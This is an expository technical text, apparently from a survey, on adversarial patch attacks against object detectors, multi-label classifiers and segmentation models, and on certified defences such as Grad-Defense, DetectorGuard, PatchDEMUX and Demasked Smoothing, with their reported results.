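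Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, placed a 100-by-100-pixel patch in the top left corner of 416-by-416 images, covering just under 6% of the area. They used only images in which no object of the target class overlapped the patch. They optimised the patch to lower the probability of that class in the grid cells where its objects were.

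Saha and colleagues measured the damage by mean average precision. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision summarises precision over levels of recall for one class, and mean average precision averages this over classes. They ignored false boxes at the patch itself, so the patch could not lower the score merely by looking like an object.

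On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes, patches optimised for each image reduced YOLOv2's mean average precision from 76.0% to 55.4%. White squares and random noise had no such effect. Average precision fell by about 35 points each for trains and aeroplanes, but by only 5 for dining tables. A single patch per class, trained on one half of the images and tested on the other, reduced precision almost as much. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, such patches reduced average precision from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

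A patch's effect weakens with distance. Sharma and colleagues report this for an earlier attack by Lee and Kolter, which also works with printed patches, and note that a larger patch can compensate. The weakening fits the way influence concentrates near the centre of a receptive field.

### Training a detector to use less context

Saha and colleagues tried to limit each detection to the pixels inside its own box. Let $y$ be the confidence of a detection with box $B$, and $A^k_{ij}$ the value in channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of an intermediate layer. The influence of that position, as a share of the total over the map, is

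$$\hat\beta_{ij} = \frac{\beta_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\beta_{ij}}, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|$$

Grad-Defense adds the term $-\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\hat\beta_{ij}$ to the training loss. The term is −0.7 if 70% of the influence comes from inside the box $B$, and it reaches its minimum of −1 when all of the influence does. The limit therefore adapts to the size of each object.

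They also tried the more direct approach of replacing the kernels in YOLOv2's later layers with 1-by-1 kernels. The table compares these and two other defences, with a separately optimised patch for each model:

| Model | Mean average precision, clean | With patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| Grad-Defense | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| 1-by-1 kernels in later layers | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Training with objects pasted into unrelated scenes | 65.7% | 60.4% |
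| Adversarial training | 70.5% | 50.5% |

The 1-by-1 kernels made the attack useless but lowered accuracy on clean images by 17 points. Saha and colleagues attribute this drop to the network's reduced capacity and to its using the same small receptive field for large objects as for small ones. Grad-Defense lowered clean accuracy by less than a point and had the highest accuracy under attack, but the patch still reduced its accuracy by 11 points.

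Grad-Defense has no proof of robustness, because it shrinks only the effective receptive field and the patch can still influence every output. Another experiment by Saha and colleagues shows that a defence can fail when the attack is adapted to it. A separate network recognised 98% of their patches, but only 5.5% once they optimised the patches to fool it as well, and the attack on YOLOv2 remained almost as strong.

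### DetectorGuard: comparing two sets of findings

Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, use a small-receptive-field classifier to check an ordinary detector instead of replacing it. Their defence addresses hiding attacks, which make a detector miss an object. It works in three steps:

1. An ordinary detector, such as YOLOv4 or Faster R-CNN, produces its usual list of boxes.
2. A BagNet-33 computes local class scores for the same image, including scores for a "background" class. From these, the defence builds an objectness map, which marks the positions that seem to belong to some object.
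3. The defence compares the boxes with the map. If the map shows a cluster of marked positions that no box accounts for, it raises an alarm. Otherwise, it returns the ordinary detector's boxes.

For the second step, a 416-by-416 image gives a 48-by-48 map of local outputs. The defence sets negative scores to zero and slides an 8-by-8 window over the map. It combines the local scores inside the window into one score per class, then adds these to every position that the window covers. At each position, the defence keeps only the highest score for a class other than background and marks the position if that score exceeds a threshold. BagNet computes the features once, so each additional window takes little extra computation.

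In the third step, the defence clears every mark that lies inside a box. It then looks for dense clusters among the remaining marks and ignores scattered ones.

BagNet's errors do little harm on clean images. If it confuses a bicycle with a motorcycle, the map is the same, because it does not record the class. If it misses a dog that YOLOv4 has found, the defence still returns YOLOv4's box. Only a cluster of false marks on the background causes a false alarm, and Xiang and Mittal set the threshold high enough to make this rare.

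### What the guarantee covers

Setting negative local scores to zero is enough to protect BagNet's sums against a hiding attack, because the attacker wants to lower the scores and they cannot fall below zero. If a window's score is the sum of 64 local scores of 5 for "dog", and the patch affects 24 of them, the total can fall from 320 to 200 at worst. Without the limit at zero, a single local score of −320 could cancel all the others. The limit does not make the sums safe for classification, where a patch can still raise the score of a wrong class without limit.

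To certify an object, Xiang and Mittal first check that the defence finds it in the clean image. For every allowed position of the patch, they then set the scores in the corrupted window to zero, rebuild the map, and check whether a cluster remains inside the object's true box. They certify the object if one remains for every position. If a patch then makes the ordinary detector miss the object, the cluster has no matching predicted box, and the defence raises an alarm.

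The guarantee is weaker than correct detection because it accepts any box that covers part of the object, even with the wrong label. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car that detects an object ahead can stop even if the label is wrong, and that only part of a patched object may be recognisable. But the matching rule does not check whether a box fits the marks it clears. If a patch made YOLOv4 report one false box as large as the image, that box would clear the entire map and prevent the alarm. A genuine box around a neighbouring object can also clear a hidden object's marks where the two overlap.

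The defence does not certify the absence of false boxes. Xiang and Mittal suggest checking each box with a second robust classifier, which they describe as an empirical defence. An attacker can also cause alarms, because a patch can raise BagNet's scores over an empty background.

### How many objects it certifies

Xiang and Mittal tested a 32-by-32 patch, which covers 0.6% of the image, at every position in 500 images per dataset. They report certified recall, the share of all real objects that have a certificate. The results below are for YOLOv4, set to find 80% of the objects in clean images (60% on MS COCO, a harder dataset with 80 classes). A patch counts as close if it lies within eight positions of the object on the feature map.

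| Dataset | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object | Objects smaller than the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| MS COCO | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% | 44.5% |
| KITTI | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% | 44.6% |

The last column partly explains the low numbers for patches on the object, as a patch can completely cover many of these objects. Larger objects are certified more often. For example, about 60% of the dogs in PASCAL VOC have a certificate against close patches.

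The first column covers far patches, the kind of attack that Saha and colleagues studied. A far patch lies at least eight positions away and the sliding window is only eight wide, so with a small receptive field the patch can hardly affect the marks on the object. In a smaller test on 50 images, certified recall for far patches was 27.3% with either one or two 32-pixel patches. Most of the missing certificates must therefore be for objects that BagNet fails to mark clearly even in a clean image, and patch size is not the main obstacle.

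A lower threshold would mark and certify more objects, but would cause more false alarms. At the chosen settings, the defence reduces YOLOv4's average precision by less than one point on all three datasets. It raises a false alarm on 4.0% of clean images in PASCAL VOC, 1.6% in MS COCO and 1.7% in KITTI. For a car camera recording 30 frames a second, a rate of 1.7% would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average, though they would probably come in clusters because neighbouring frames are similar. Xiang and Mittal suggest using information from several frames to reduce false alarms.

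Replacing the limit at zero with robust masking lowered certified recall for patches on the object from 8.3% to 4.7% on PASCAL VOC, in tests that assumed a perfect ordinary detector. Masking protects against scores that are too high, which hiding attacks do not rely on, and it removes some of the evidence for the object. BagNet and the matching step together take about as long as YOLOv4, so the defence adds almost no delay with a second GPU and roughly doubles the time without one.

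### One yes-or-no question per class

A multi-label classifier lists the classes present in an image without locating them. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, treat this as a separate yes-or-no problem for each class ("Is there a dog?", "Is there a bicycle?") and apply an existing single-label defence to each. An image can then have a certificate for some classes but not for others. If $TP$ is the number of present classes with a certificate, $FN$ the number of present classes without one, and $FP$ the number of absent classes without one, then

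$$\text{certified precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{certified recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

These formulas assume that the attacker can change every uncertified answer at once. A single patch often cannot. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a picture with a dog, a bicycle and people, none of which has a certificate. A patch in the bottom left corner might hide the dog or the bicycle, while only a patch near the top might hide the people. The patch cannot be in both places, so at least one of the three answers stays correct. If $V_c$ is the set of positions from which a patch might hide class $c$, the number of missed classes is at most

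$$\max_{\ell}\; \#\{c : \ell \in V_c\}$$

In the example, this value is 2 instead of 3, which raises certified recall from zero to one third. CostCert uses a similar argument to avoid counting the same corrupted vote for two rivals.

The framework accepts small-receptive-field defences, but Jacob and colleagues propose a separate network for each class in that case. Their experiments use PatchCleanser, which works with any existing multi-label classifier. With a vision transformer and patches covering 2% of the image, average precision was as follows:

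| Dataset | No defence | Clean, with defence | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

On MS COCO, taking the patch's position into account raised certified average precision from 41.8% to 44.9%. The true value may be higher, because the calculation lets the attacker use one position to hide classes and another to add false ones. Jacob and colleagues averaged precision only over recall levels above 25%, so these figures are not comparable with those for detectors. Precision also depends heavily on how many classes the user wants to guarantee, falling from 95.7% at a certified recall of 25% to 26.4% at 75%. Many objects in MS COCO are small enough for PatchCleanser's masks to hide.

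Each pass through the network gives a score for every class, so answering all 80 questions takes far less than 80 times as long as answering one. With 36 masks, one question took 1.45 seconds per image and all 80 took 5.67, compared with 0.03 for the undefended classifier. With 16 masks, the time for all 80 fell to 1.89 seconds, and average precision dropped by at most 2 points.

### A label for every pixel

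Semantic segmentation gives each pixel a class, such as "road" or "sky". A small receptive field would make it easy to guarantee a limit on how many labels a patch can change. On a 512-by-512 image, a square patch covering 1% of the area is about 51 pixels wide. If each label depended only on the 17-by-17 square around its pixel, the patch could change the labels of at most 67 by 67 pixels, or 1.7% of the image.

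However, many of the unchanged labels would be wrong. A white pixel may belong to a wall, a ceiling or a shirt, and if the square around it is all white, the network cannot distinguish them. A classifier can tolerate such squares because it adds up the outputs across the image, and clearer squares decide the total. In segmentation, each local output is final, so no sum or vote corrects it. Training widened the effective receptive field of the street-scene network that Luo and colleagues studied to about 150 pixels, which suggests that the task requires about that much context. With a strict limit of 150 pixels, the patch in the example could change 15% of the labels.

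*Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces Demasked Smoothing, which masks the input instead of changing the network. The method works with any segmentation model and needs no retraining. On ADE20K, a collection of scenes with a label for every pixel, it certified an average of 63% of pixel predictions for detecting a patch covering 1% of the image, and 46% for recovering the labels when the patch covered 0.5%.

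According to Zhou and colleagues, Yatsura and colleagues also proposed the argument behind MRCert's certificates for images that may already contain a patch.
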